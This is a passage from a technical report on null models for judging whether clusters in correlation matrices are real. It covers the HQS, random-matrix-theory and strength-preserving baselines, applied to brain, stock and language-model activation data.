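Rescaling each random matrix using its own diagonal, as in step 4, avoids an error when the input is a covariance matrix. *R/random_graphs.R*, a file in the brainGraph package for R, implements the algorithm but divides by the standard deviations of the real variables instead. Suppose 10 of 1,000 neurons have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. The algorithm gives every neuron roughly the average variance, 1.99. Dividing by the real standard deviations then leaves most neurons with a correlation of about 2 with themselves and correlations with one another that are about twice as large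 as they should be. To test a correlation matrix, researchers can also start from that matrix directly, so that the mean and variance they match are those of the correlations.

### What the HQS null keeps and loses

The HQS null keeps the mean and variance of the correlations, apart from small random differences between draws. It therefore also keeps the effective dimension, which depends only on these two numbers and N. In the example, the effective dimension is about 74 for both the data and the random matrices. So the null already accounts for the relatively few directions that the neurons' activity uses, and for the triangles this creates.

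The HQS null doesn't preserve the differences in strength between neurons. All neurons have the same expected strength, about 50 in the example. Chance makes some stronger than others in any one draw, with a standard deviation of about 22, but strengths in a real layer can vary a lot more. In the earlier example, where a shared signal drives half the neurons strongly and half weakly, the strengths would be about 360 and 45 in a layer of 1,000, and the strongly driven half would very likely look like a surprising cluster when compared with the HQS null. Masuda and colleagues (2018) found that tests against this null find significant clusters even in matrices constructed to have none beyond what the strengths produce.

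The HQS null also does not preserve the shape of the correlation distribution. Each entry is the sum of many random products, so with normal random numbers and 99 dimensions the histogram is close to a bell curve. The highest of the 499,500 correlations would be around 0.5 in a typical draw. If the real layer has a few thousand pairs above 0.8, no HQS matrix will reproduce them.

How much this matters depends on the data. In the same 2018 paper, the HQS null roughly reproduced the distribution of correlations in five data sets: a questionnaire, two brain scans, and Japanese and American stock returns. Plotting a histogram of the real correlations over histograms from a few random matrices is a quick way to check whether the match is good enough.

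### Matching more of the distribution

Hirschberger and colleagues describe two extensions that draw the random numbers from distributions other than the normal. One uses lognormal numbers to match the variance of the diagonal entries as well. In their test with 1,000 stocks, this extension needed 37 hidden dimensions, and the histogram of random covariances was almost indistinguishable from the real one. A correlation matrix doesn't need the diagonal matched, because its diagonal entries are all 1, but the test shows that skewed random numbers can sometimes reproduce the shape of the off-diagonal distribution better.

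The other extension also matches the skewness, which measures how much longer one tail of the distribution is than the other. It uses a more flexible family of distributions, but the fitting procedure can be slow and may fail for numerical reasons. Hirschberger and colleagues also warn that the choice of distribution could change how the entries of the matrix depend on one another. This matters when testing for clusters because, if the random numbers have a long tail, a few neurons may get very large values in the same hidden dimension. Those neurons will then correlate strongly with one another, so the null will contain a small cluster.

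Zalesky and colleagues proposed a fine-tuned, heuristic variant of the HQS algorithm for brain networks, but it has not become the standard version. *Clustering Coefficients for Correlation Networks*, the 2018 paper by Masuda, Kojaku and Sano, and the brainGraph package all use the basic algorithm instead. When a study reports an "HQS null", it is worth checking which version the researchers used.

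Other generators were designed for different purposes. *A method for generating realistic correlation matrices* (2011) starts with a chosen structure, such as a set of groups, and adds noise. This is useful for simulating data with known clusters, but a null model should not have such a chosen structure. *A New Method for Generating Random Correlation Matrices* (2022) is more general and can, in principle, draw from any probability distribution over non-singular correlation matrices (those with no zero eigenvalues). It also lets the researcher control the centre and spread of the random matrices.

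Even with this flexibility, the researcher would still have to find a distribution over matrices that all share the real histogram and are otherwise as random as possible. A probability distribution over matrices specifies how likely each matrix is, whereas the correlation distribution is a property of one matrix. The restriction to non-singular matrices also rules out layers with more neurons than tokens, because their correlation matrices always have at least one eigenvalue equal to 0.

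An alternative is to start with the real correlation matrix and repeatedly swap two of its values, rejecting any swap that makes the matrix invalid. This keeps the histogram exactly, but it can get stuck when the clusters are strong. Suppose that 1,000 neurons form 50 clusters of 20, with correlations of about 0.77 inside clusters and 0.04 between them. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the HQS null is the same as before. Swapping one correlation of 0.77 with one of 0.04 would leave two neurons in the same cluster correlated at 0.04 with each other but at 0.77 with the other 18 members. By the transitivity bound, two neurons that each correlate at 0.77 with a third must correlate with each other at about 0.18 or more, so the swap is invalid. Every other swap that would change the matrix is also invalid.

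Even a method that didn't get stuck would have very little to randomise. If two neurons both correlate at 0.77 with a third, they must correlate at 0.77 with each other, because 0.04 is too low and the histogram contains no other value. Every valid matrix with this histogram therefore consists of completely separate clusters, and only their membership and sizes can vary.

So a null that keeps the whole distribution can make obvious clusters look unsurprising, because the distribution already implies that there must be clusters. The HQS null would make the same clusters look very surprising, because it compares them only with what the distribution's mean and variance imply. Both results would be correct, since the two nulls test different things. Real distributions are smoother than this one, so the difference will usually be less extreme. But if the real histogram has a long tail of strong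 correlations that the HQS matrices lack, a significant result under the HQS null may come partly from that tail.

### Three null models on the same brain data

Hosseini and Kesler tested how much the choice of null model matters, using brain scans of 31 healthy children and adolescents and 28 survivors of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. They measured grey matter volume in 90 brain regions and, within each group, correlated the regions across people, so each person corresponds to a token. They then kept between 22% and 50% of the region pairs as links.

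They compared these networks with three types of random network, using 20 of each:

- Rewired networks keep the number of links at every region but change which regions they join.
- HQS networks come from random covariance matrices with the same mean and variance, thresholded to give the same number of links.
- Shuffled-data networks come from randomising the volumes within each person and then calculating the correlations again.

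All three comparisons gave a small-world index above 1 for the healthy group, but the indices differed significantly from one another. The HQS null gave the lowest, at less than 1.2. This is expected if much of the apparent organisation comes from the way correlations constrain one another, since the rewired networks ignore those constraints.

The choice also affected the comparison between healthy people and leukaemia survivors. The table gives the p values for the difference between the groups over the full range of link densities.

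| Null model | Clustering coefficient | Small-world index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewired links | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| HQS | 0.151 | 0.076 |
| Shuffled data | 0.371 | 0.247 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, a researcher would report a difference in clustering with rewired networks but not with either of the other null models. Which null model gives a significant result can change with the share of links kept. When Hosseini and Kesler kept only the strongest 22% to 30% of links, the small-world index differed significantly between the groups with the HQS null (p = 0.047) but not with rewired networks (p = 0.058). For path length, even the direction of the group difference depended on the null model at some densities.

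These p values are not strong evidence about leukaemia, because the groups are small, the study includes many comparisons, and 0.047 and 0.058 are practically the same. The more useful finding is that analysing the same scans with a different null model can change the conclusion.

The shuffled-data null performed poorly because its correlations did not have the same distribution as the real ones. Shuffling the measurements removes the real relationships and leaves mostly chance correlations. With 31 people, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is large enough to produce some triangles. With a million independent tokens, the standard deviation would be only 0.001. Shuffling a language model's activations would therefore produce a null with almost no correlations, and nearly any real layer would look clustered by comparison.

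The HQS null closely matched the distribution of the real correlations, and Hosseini and Kesler consider it better than rewiring for judging the clustering coefficient. They consider it worse for judging path lengths because it doesn't preserve the number of links at each region. Its random networks can also be disconnected, and their measurements varied more from draw to draw than those of the rewired networks. They conclude that none of the three nulls is ideal, and call for one that preserves both the correlation distribution and the number of links at each region.

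The same pattern appears outside brain anatomy. When Masuda, Kojaku and Sano compared their five data sets with independent white noise, all five had significantly high clustering coefficients under both definitions they used. When they used the HQS null instead, the result depended on the data set and the definition. Neither study tested Q in this comparison, so the effect on a search for clusters could differ in size.

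## Baselines from random matrix theory

The HQS null takes the size of the correlations as given and tests whether their arrangement is unusual. Random matrix theory, the mathematics of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, provides a baseline that assumes the neurons are uncorrelated. It describes the correlation matrix they would produce when recorded on a limited number of tokens.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

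Even unrelated neurons rarely have a sample correlation of exactly 0. On L independent tokens, the correlation between two of them varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√L. With unlimited tokens, every eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be 1. With L tokens, the small errors across the table combine and spread the eigenvalues out on both sides of 1. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the spread. When N and L are both large, the eigenvalues for N independent neurons lie between two edges:

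λ₋ = (1 − √(N/L))²

λ₊ = (1 + √(N/L))²

Between the edges, the density of eigenvalues at λ is (L/N) × √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πλ). For 1,000 neurons, the edges are:

| Tokens (L) | Lower edge | Upper edge | Noise in one correlation (1/√L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.31 | 2.09 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.001 |

The edges depend only on the ratio N/L, so they are the same for 10,000 neurons on 50,000 tokens as for 1,000 neurons on 5,000. The edges are also quite sharp. For 1,000 unrelated neurons on 5,000 tokens, the largest eigenvalue would usually be within about 0.03 of 2.09, so an eigenvalue of 2.2 would be strong evidence that some of the neurons are correlated.

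### When a real signal separates from the noise

A real correlation does not always produce an outlier eigenvalue. The spiked covariance model describes when it does. In this model, the true correlation matrix (the one from unlimited tokens) has eigenvalues of 1 except for a few larger ones, called spikes. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, give a condition that comes to this: a spike is visible in the sample only if its true eigenvalue ℓ is greater than 1 + √(N/L). *EigenShield* (2025), a paper on models that process both images and text, gives the formula for where it then appears:

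sample eigenvalue = ℓ + (N/L) × ℓ/(ℓ − 1)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 neurons correlate at 0.05 with one another and all other correlations are 0. The largest true eigenvalue is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. With 5,000 tokens the threshold is 1.45, so the spike is visible in the sample, at about 2.36. The sample eigenvector is a rough guide to which neurons belong to the group. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the squared cosine of the angle between it and the true eigenvector is about 0.64. If the 20 neurons correlated at only 0.02, the largest true eigenvalue would be 1.38, below the threshold, and the spike would be indistinguishable from the noise eigenvalues.

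*EigenShield* mistakenly gives the threshold for ℓ as (1 + √(N/L))². That expression is the upper edge, where the sample eigenvalue appears when ℓ is exactly at the threshold. With 5,000 tokens, the error would raise the threshold from 1.45 to 2.09.

More tokens make much weaker correlations detectable. The next table gives the smallest correlation that produces an outlier among 1,000 neurons, assuming the neurons named at the top of each column all correlate equally with one another and no other pairs are correlated.

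| Tokens (L) | All 1,000 neurons | A group of 20 | A single pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

With a million tokens, a single pair of neurons that correlate at 0.04 is enough to produce an outlier. It would be very surprising if a real layer had no correlations that strong, so outliers in a large recording are almost no evidence about clusters.

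### MacMahon and Garlaschelli's modularity

The best-known way to use the law in a cluster search comes from research on stock markets. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2014), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, use the eigenvalues to split a correlation matrix into three parts. Each eigenvalue λ, with its eigenvector v (scaled to length 1), contributes λ × v_i × v_j to the correlation between neurons i and j, and these contributions add up to the whole matrix. The parts are:

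- noise, which collects the contributions of all eigenvalues up to the upper edge
- the global mode, which is the contribution of the largest eigenvalue when it reflects a signal shared by nearly all neurons
- the remainder, which collects the contributions of all the other outliers

The four-neuron example from the start of the report is far too small for the law to apply, but the arithmetic is the same. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) contributes 0.4 to every entry of the correlation matrix. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) contributes 0.4 inside the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} and −0.4 between them. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) contributes 0.2 where two neurons have the same sign and −0.2 where their signs differ. The correlation between neurons 1 and 2 is therefore 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the first pattern is the global mode and the last is noise, removing both leaves 0.4 inside the two pairs and −0.4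 between them, which makes the clusters obvious.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli then replace the expected correlations in the formula for modularity:

Q₂ = (1/T) Σ (ρ_ij − noise_ij)

Q₃ = (1/T) Σ (ρ_ij − noise_ij − global_ij)

The sums and T are the same as in the earlier formula. Q₁ subtracts only the 1s on the diagonal, as if the recording were infinitely long. Q₂ is for data without a global mode. A strong global mode makes nearly all correlations positive, so Q₁ and Q₂ tend to put everything into one cluster. To find smaller clusters, the researcher can repeat the procedure inside each cluster until nothing splits further.

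They tested Q₃ on simulated data with 1,000 series, 50,000 time points and eight clusters of between 35 and 215 members. Each series was the sum of a signal shared by its cluster, a global signal shared by all series, and its own noise. In all nine combinations of noise and global signal, the search recovered the clusters perfectly or almost perfectly. The test was easy, because when all three components are equally strong, even the smallest cluster has an eigenvalue of at least 12, well above the upper edge of 1.30. All nine data sets contained clusters, so the test could not show whether the method finds clusters where there are none.

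They then applied it to 445 stocks from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over 2,500 trading days. The law puts the upper edge at about 2.02. The largest eigenvalue was about 175, and a handful of others were also above the edge. When they shuffled the days separately for each stock, the eigenvalues returned to the range the law gives. Q₃ produced five clusters, which partly matched industries. All the energy stocks were in one cluster, all the financial stocks in another and all the information technology stocks in a third. Searching inside the technology cluster separated software from semiconductors. Three search algorithms gave similar clusters, and so did prices sampled at intervals from one minute to two days.

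This is good evidence that the clusters are stable, and their match with industries suggests that they are meaningful. After the subtraction, correlations are positive within clusters and negative between them, but this is not evidence because the best division always has this property (apart from ties), as MacMahon and Garlaschelli prove. If two clusters had a positive total correlation between them, merging them would raise Q.

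The case against ordinary modularity is weaker. For a correlation matrix, ordinary modularity sets the expected correlation between two neurons to the product of their correlations with the summed activity of all neurons. MacMahon and Garlaschelli object that unrelated neurons would not produce such values, and that the score gives less weight to large clusters. In one of their examples, the expected correlation is 0.75 inside a cluster of 502 and nearly 0 inside a cluster of 4. But the actual correlations in that example are 1 within clusters and 0 between them, so every pair within a cluster still exceeds its expected value, every pair across clusters falls below it, and the correct division scores highest.

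They also report that using the ordinary score put all 445 stocks into one cluster. A single cluster always scores exactly 0, while leaving every stock on its own scores more than 0 under their formula, which includes each stock's correlation with itself. A search that maximised this score could not have ended with one cluster, so the result probably reflects how they ran the search.

The method also fixes the noise level at 1, which is too high when the global mode is strong. In the S&P data, the eigenvalues sum to 445 and the largest is 175, so the other 444 average about 0.61. Scaling the noise level down to that average would lower the upper edge from 2.02 to about 1.23. As it stands, the method assigns any weak cluster with an eigenvalue between 1.23 and 2.02 to the noise part.

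### Correlated is not the same as clustered

The Marchenko-Pastur law helps a researcher decide whether neurons are correlated beyond sampling noise, but it can't establish whether correlations of the observed size are arranged in clusters.

Suppose the true correlation matrix of 1,000 neurons is a random draw from the HQS null, with a mean correlation of 0, a standard deviation of 0.10, and no clusters built in. The activity uses 100 dimensions, so 100 eigenvalues are above 0, and they range from about 4.7 to 17.3. On 100,000 tokens the upper edge is 1.21, so all 100 exceed it and count as outliers. The noise part is then 0 everywhere and Q₂ subtracts nothing, so the search can fit clusters to the chance arrangement of the correlations.

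When the mean correlation is 0, the HQS null is equivalent to recording unrelated neurons on only 100 tokens, regardless of the length of the real recording. Its matrices therefore follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, with an upper edge of 17.3. An eigenvalue of 5 in such a layer is far larger than sampling noise would produce, but it is ordinary for correlations of that size.

A smooth gradient also produces outliers. Suppose every neuron responds to one shared signal, such as how formal the text is, with weights spread evenly from −0.6 to 0.6. The correlation between two neurons is the product of their weights, and the matrix has a single outlier at about 121. Q₂ is highest when the search splits the neurons into two clusters, 500 with positive weights and 500 with negative weights. But this split separates neurons with weights of 0.01 and −0.01, which behave almost identically, and the data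 contain no gap there. The HQS null would not prevent this mistake, since its largest eigenvalue would be only about 23. Q₃ would prevent it if the researcher treated the one outlier as the global mode, but a layer with two such signals would still have an outlier left.

Armanetti, Cecchetti, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2026), in *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data*, ran into this problem when grouping people by their questionnaire answers. They simulated 1,000 people answering 60 questions that measured four underlying traits. In two of the simulated data sets, everyone came from the same population. A search on the raw answers still divided these people into clusters along the main direction of variation, even after the researchers had removed the global mode.

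They note that K clusters should produce K − 1 eigenvalues above the edge, but that shared traits in a uniform population can produce a similar set. They also tried subtracting the noise part, but found no version that suppressed false clusters without losing real ones. They instead estimated each person's traits, compared people on those traits, removed only the global mode, and tested the result against 150 resampled data sets. Q was then significant in all eight populations with four real groups and in neither uniform population.

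Geography has a similar effect. Sarzynska, Leicht and colleagues explain in *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) that places close together tend to have stronger links, which can hide other influences. They describe an earlier study of mobile phone calls in Belgium, in which standard modularity found geographical groups. The split between French and Flemish speakers appeared only when the researchers included distance in the null model. Neurons don't usually have a location that a researcher could include this way, so a gradient among them is harder to correct for.

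Even when the law fits the noise well, these baselines leave out other properties of the data. Masuda and colleagues point out, for example, that none is intended to preserve each neuron's strength.

### Whether activations meet the assumptions

The law assumes that the neurons are independent of one another and that the tokens they are recorded on are also independent. The test targets only the neurons' independence, so a failure of any other assumption can produce a false positive.

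Tokens in a text are not independent. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran two language models on passages from a large text collection and approximated each token's activation vector with a combination of the vectors before it. With 500 earlier tokens, the combination captured up to 80% of the variance. Some of this would occur without any dependence, since 500 arbitrary directions would capture a quarter of the variance in a 2,000-dimensional layer with no structure, but the dependence is still strong.

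If a million tokens are only about as informative as 30,000 independent ones, as in the earlier smoothing example, the true upper edge for 1,000 unrelated neurons is about 1.40. A researcher who put a million into the formula would get 1.06 and count more than a third of the eigenvalues as outliers. Shuffling each neuron's outputs, as MacMahon and Garlaschelli did with stocks, doesn't reveal the error, because it also destroys the dependence between neighbouring tokens. Shifting each neuron's whole record by a different random number of tokens, wrapping around at the end, is better because it breaks the link between neurons but keeps each one's autocorrelation. Using only one token from each passage also helps.

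Lubana and colleagues also found that the activations are not stationary: their statistics change along a passage. The dependence on earlier tokens varies with position, and the activations span more dimensions later in the text. Pooling tokens from all positions therefore mixes different correlation matrices. If the average outputs of two neurons both rise along a passage, the two neurons will correlate in the pooled data even if they are uncorrelated at every position.

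Sparse activations cause a different problem, because chance overlaps between neurons can produce false outliers. Suppose 1,000 neurons are each active on 5 of 100,000 tokens, chosen independently at random. About 125 pairs will share a token, each with a correlation of about 0.2. If one neuron shares a token with each of two others, the correlation matrix of the three has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.28, which is above the edge of 1.21. About 20 groups of three or more neurons would be linked this way, producing about 20 false outliers. Moderately heavy tails seem to matter much less, since stock returns have them and MacMahon and Garlaschelli's shuffled returns still matched the law. Shifted records keep each neuron's values, so they also give the correct edge for sparse neurons.

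Real activations also may not fit the spiked model, in which a few outliers stand apart from a mass of noise. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the eigenvalues in the feed-forward layers of language models as a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k^(−α). With 1,000 neurons and α = 1, for example, the largest eigenvalue is about 134, the second 67 and the third 45, with no clear break between outliers and the rest. About 64 eigenvalues are above the upper edge for 5,000 tokens, 110 for 100,000 tokens and 125 for a million, so the number of outliers mostly reflects how much text the researcher used.

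Eigenvalues can follow a power law without any modules. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives such a law for embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. Under its assumptions, the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to the frequency of the k-th most common token, so token frequencies alone can produce large eigenvalues.

### Outliers in untrained layers

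Training isn't necessary for outliers either. Paquette and Xiao (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, analyse a layer with random weights followed by a polynomial activation function (the nonlinear step that turns a neuron's summed input into its output). If the eigenvalues of the input follow a power law, the eigenvalues of the layer's output follow a power law with the same exponent, apart from a logarithmic correction.

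Wang and colleagues study networks with several random layers. Under their conditions, input without spikes produces no outliers in any layer, although the eigenvalues follow a wider version of the Marchenko-Pastur law. Spikes in the input can pass from layer to layer, gradually weakening. In their simulation, a mixture of three groups of examples produced visible outliers in the hidden layers of an untrained network.

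Even independent inputs lead to outliers in some cases. *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks* (Benigni and Péché, 2022) shows that this depends on the activation function and on the kurtosis of the weights and inputs, which measures how heavy their tails are. Odd functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, produce no outliers, but squaring can. With 1,000 neurons, 1,000 normally distributed inputs and 10,000 tokens, the paper's formula gives a largest eigenvalue of 2.2, above the upper edge of 1.73.

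Their theorem covers tables from which each neuron's mean has not been subtracted, so only part of it carries over to correlations. Heavy-tailed weights give neurons different average outputs, and subtracting the means removes that effect but not the effect of the inputs. If a token's input vector is long, the squared responses of all the neurons tend to be large together, which gives them a shared signal. A correlation matrix can therefore have a global mode that reflects only the length of the input vectors.

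### The law in studies of language models

The studies below use the law to separate signal from noise in language models, not to test clusters of neurons. Its assumptions are most plausible for weights, which are independent random numbers before training. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the weight matrices of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with the law. It uses singular values, which play the role of eigenvalues for matrices that need not be symmetric. Weight directions outside the law's range overlapped strongly with the main directions of the activations, while a matrix that stayed entirely within the range had almost no overlap. There was no overlap before training, but after 1,000 training steps the directions with the largest singular values had begun to align. An outlier among the weights' singular values is good evidence of learning,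 because the law correctly describes the untrained weights. Activations have no such baseline, because they can be correlated even in an untrained layer.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) applies the Marchenko-Pastur law directly to activations to detect hallucinations (answers that sound plausible but are false or unsupported). The method collects the activation vectors of the most recent tokens as a model writes, with windows of 25 to 50 tokens working best. It calculates features of the eigenvalues, including their distance from the law, and feeds these to a small classifier trained on labelled answers. Across seven models, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.82 and 0.94 for hallucinations. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a factual one, so guessing would give 0.5. For questions from an unfamiliar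 domain, the area was between 0.85 and 0.96.

They interpret a spectrum close to the law as a sign that the model's representation is breaking down into noise. They justify this by saying that language models apply LayerNorm, which centres and rescales each token's activation vector, and that training leaves the neurons only weakly correlated. But LayerNorm works across the neurons for one token at a time. It makes all the vectors about equally long, which would remove the length effect described above, but it doesn't remove correlations between neurons or the dependence between tokens, which is considerable in a window of 30 consecutive tokens.

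The detection results don't settle the interpretation either, because a trained classifier can use a feature whether it is higher or lower for hallucinated answers. Ettori and colleagues report that hallucinated answers are closer to the law and have flatter spectra, but also that they concentrate variance in a few dominant directions, which would normally move a spectrum further from the law. The classifier may also be partly detecting a mismatch between question and passage, since the factual answers came from questions that belonged to the passage and most hallucinated ones presumably came from unrelated questions.

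*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) also uses outliers, in this case to compress networks. Its method keeps only the eigenvectors of a layer's activations whose eigenvalues lie above the upper edge, retrains the smaller network to reproduce the previous version's outputs, and then repeats the process for further layers. The method removed about 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, while average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8%. It also removed about 48% of the parameters of an image-recognition network, whose accuracy rose by 0.7%.

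Ettori concludes that outliers are the directions relevant to the task, and *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), a longer thesis by the same author, calls them carriers of causal information. The results show that the network doesn't need most of the discarded directions after retraining. They are weaker evidence that the law's edge correctly separates signal from noise. The edge depends on an estimate of the noise variance, which the user sets by choosing a quantile of the observed eigenvalues, and quantiles around the median gave the best balance between size and accuracy. One could test the law itself by varying the number of leading directions kept, without using the edge to choose it, and checking whether accuracy starts to fall at the cutoff the law predicts.

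## Null models that also keep neuron totals or the spectrum

The HQS null treats all neurons alike. In a real layer, some neurons follow the overall activity closely and others hardly at all. This difference alone can look like a cluster. A strength-preserving null accounts for this difference by keeping each neuron's total correlation. A spectrum-preserving null keeps all the eigenvalues instead.

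### How differences in strength look like clusters

In their review of correlation networks, Masuda and colleagues show that when every neuron is rescaled to variance 1, a neuron's strength plus 1 (for its correlation with itself) equals its covariance with the summed activity of the whole layer. A neuron with high strength therefore closely follows the layer's overall activity.

In the earlier example, one shared signal drives half of 1,000 neurons strongly and the other half weakly. A search that uses the average correlation as the expected value for every pair groups the 500 strong neurons together and leaves each weak neuron on its own, for a Q of 0.54. But all the neurons respond to the same signal and differ only in how strongly they respond.

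A strength-preserving null gives expected correlations of 0.639 between two strong neurons, 0.081 between a strong and a weak one, and 0.009 between two weak ones. The real values are 0.64, 0.08 and 0.01, so subtracting the expected values leaves almost nothing, and the best Q drops to about 0.003.

### The strength-preserving null

Masuda and colleagues introduced this null in their 2018 paper on the configuration model, the network-science name for a null that keeps each node's total. They consider random activation matrices with N rows and L columns and require that, averaged over many draws, each neuron has its real variance, which is 1 for a correlation matrix, and its real strength.

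Many probability distributions meet these constraints. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds the least structure beyond the constraints. The constraints involve only squares and products of the neurons' outputs, so the result is a multivariate normal distribution. Each column is an independent draw with mean 0 and a covariance matrix Σ, whose inverse has a simple form:

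(Σ⁻¹)_ij = β_i + β_j, for two different neurons i and j

(Σ⁻¹)_ii = α_i + 2β_i

Each neuron has one α and one β, so a layer of 1,000 neurons needs 2,000 numbers to describe 499,500 expected correlations. No formula gives these numbers directly, so Masuda and colleagues find them by gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps:

1. Start with a guess for every α and β, and invert the resulting matrix to get Σ.
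2. Add ε × (Σ_ii − 1) to each α_i. If a neuron's variance is too high, this lowers it.
3. Add 2ε × (row sum i of Σ − row sum i of the real matrix) to each β_i, which moves the neuron's strength towards its real value.
4. Repeat until the variances and strengths match. They used a step size ε of 0.0001.

The entries of Σ are then the expected correlations e_ij in the formula for Q. To get random matrices for a significance test, the researcher draws L columns from the normal distribution, computes their covariance matrix and rescales it to have 1s on its diagonal. The correlations vary from draw to draw by up to about 1/√L. Masuda and colleagues set L to the length of the real recording. If that is unknown, they suggest using the number of positive eigenvalues.

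The fitted matrices matched the real strengths almost perfectly in all five data sets. They lacked most of the real matrices' other structure. In a simulation with 500 series in four clusters of different sizes, the original matrix had four large eigenvalues, and a random matrix from the null model had only one.

The method makes the activation matrices as random as possible, but this doesn't necessarily make the correlation matrices as random as possible. Masuda and colleagues accept this bias because real correlation matrices are also computed from data.

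### A test on matrices without built-in clusters

The fitted matrix Σ is useful for checking other nulls because it contains realistic differences in strength and as little other structure as possible. A good method should find no clusters in it. Masuda and colleagues fitted Σ to each of their five data sets, ran a Louvain search on it with four other baselines, and compared the best Q with the best Q values from 1,000 random matrices.

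With the HQS null, which uses the average correlation for every pair, the search found significant clusters in all five:

| Data behind the fitted matrix | Variables | Samples | Q | Average random Q | z score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation questionnaire | 30 | 686 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| Brain scan 1 | 264 | 4,760 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 35.4 |
| Brain scan 2 | 264 | 4,760 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 41.9 |
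| Japanese stocks | 264 | 4,903 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 7.8 |
| US stocks | 325 | 5,323 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 9.3 |

The p value was 0.007 for the questionnaire and below 0.001 for the rest. This is strong evidence that a significant result against the HQS null can come entirely from differences in strength.

A baseline that expects no correlation between any two variables gave significant clusters in the two brain scans but not in the other three data sets. MacMahon and Garlaschelli's two baselines subtract either the noise part of the matrix or both the noise part and the global mode. Subtracting only the noise gave a significant result only for the questionnaire, and subtracting both gave no significant results. Masuda and colleagues conclude that MacMahon and Garlaschelli's two baselines are reasonable for finding clusters.

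The evidence for subtracting noise alone is weak, however, because four of the five reported results probably contain an error. This baseline leaves the global mode in place, so putting all the stocks into one cluster should give a Q of nearly 1, but the reported Q is 0.01 for both sets of stocks. The reported scores for the two brain scans are too low for the same reason.

Subtracting the global mode as well makes more sense here, because the global mode accounts for nearly all the differences in strength, and removing it leaves hardly any correlation for the search to group. But neither baseline provides a way to generate random matrices, so Masuda and colleagues used HQS matrices for the comparison. HQS matrices still have a lot of structure after this subtraction (average Q between 0.09 and 0.56), so a significant result is hard to get.

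### Results on the real data

They then searched the real correlation matrices. The table shows the results with the strength-preserving null and the p values with MacMahon and Garlaschelli's two baselines. (The text of the paper names the same baseline for two conflicting results, so these figures come from its tables.)

| Data | Q, strength-preserving | Average random Q | z score | p, noise subtracted | p, noise and global mode subtracted |
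| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | 0.20 | 0.03 | 10.1 | 0.044 | 1.000 |
| Brain scan 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 83.3 | 0.493 | 1.000 |
| Brain scan 2 | 1.36 | 0.05 | 110.7 | 0.013 | 0.999 |
| Japanese stocks | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.0 | below 0.001 | 1.000 |
| US stocks | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.1 | below 0.001 | 1.000 |

Q can exceed 1 here because the formula divides by the sum of all correlations, which is small when positive and negative values nearly cancel.

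With the strength-preserving null, all five data sets have significant clusters. With both noise and the global mode subtracted, none do, and the Q of every data set is below the random average. The two significant results for stocks in the fifth column are not evidence of clusters, because the search put all the stocks into a single cluster.

Differences between the random matrices probably explain most of this disagreement. The strength-preserving matrices contain little beyond the global mode and some sampling noise, so their clustering is easy to exceed. The HQS matrices have the same mean and variance of correlations as the data, and their clustering is much harder to exceed.

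The brain scans were even more likely to be called significant because their time points were not independent. The researchers had kept only fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz, so the 4,760 time points at 0.72-second intervals were equivalent to roughly 600 independent ones. Noise in the random correlations should therefore have been nearly three times as large. That would raise the average random Q from 0.05 to perhaps 0.14, still far below 0.95 and 1.36.

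The clusters can also be checked against labels, such as visual or motor, that an earlier study gave each brain region. With the strength-preserving null, two regions with the same label were in the same cluster 62% of the time in the first scan, compared with 32% for two random regions, a ratio of 1.97. The ratio was 2.00 in the second scan. With MacMahon and Garlaschelli's baselines, it was between 1.31 and 1.46. The higher ratios favour the strength-preserving null, although the labels are not fully independent evidence because the earlier study also grouped regions by their correlations.

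Agreement between the two participants suggests the opposite. Masuda and colleagues took all pairs of regions that shared a cluster in at least one participant and calculated the fraction that shared one in both. This fraction was 0.567 with noise subtracted, 0.418 with noise and the global mode subtracted, and 0.313 with the strength-preserving null.

Much of that gap comes from cluster size, since two divisions into a few large clusters overlap a lot by chance. Unrelated divisions with the same cluster sizes would score about 0.37, 0.25 and 0.19. The observed scores are 1.5, 1.7 and 1.6 times those values, so no baseline is clearly better. Two participants are also too few to settle the question.

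The null can reverse the result of counting triangles. A standard weighted clustering coefficient was significantly lower than under the strength-preserving null in all five data sets. A coefficient that corrects for indirect correlations was higher than under that null in all five, significantly in four.

### What keeping the strengths leaves out

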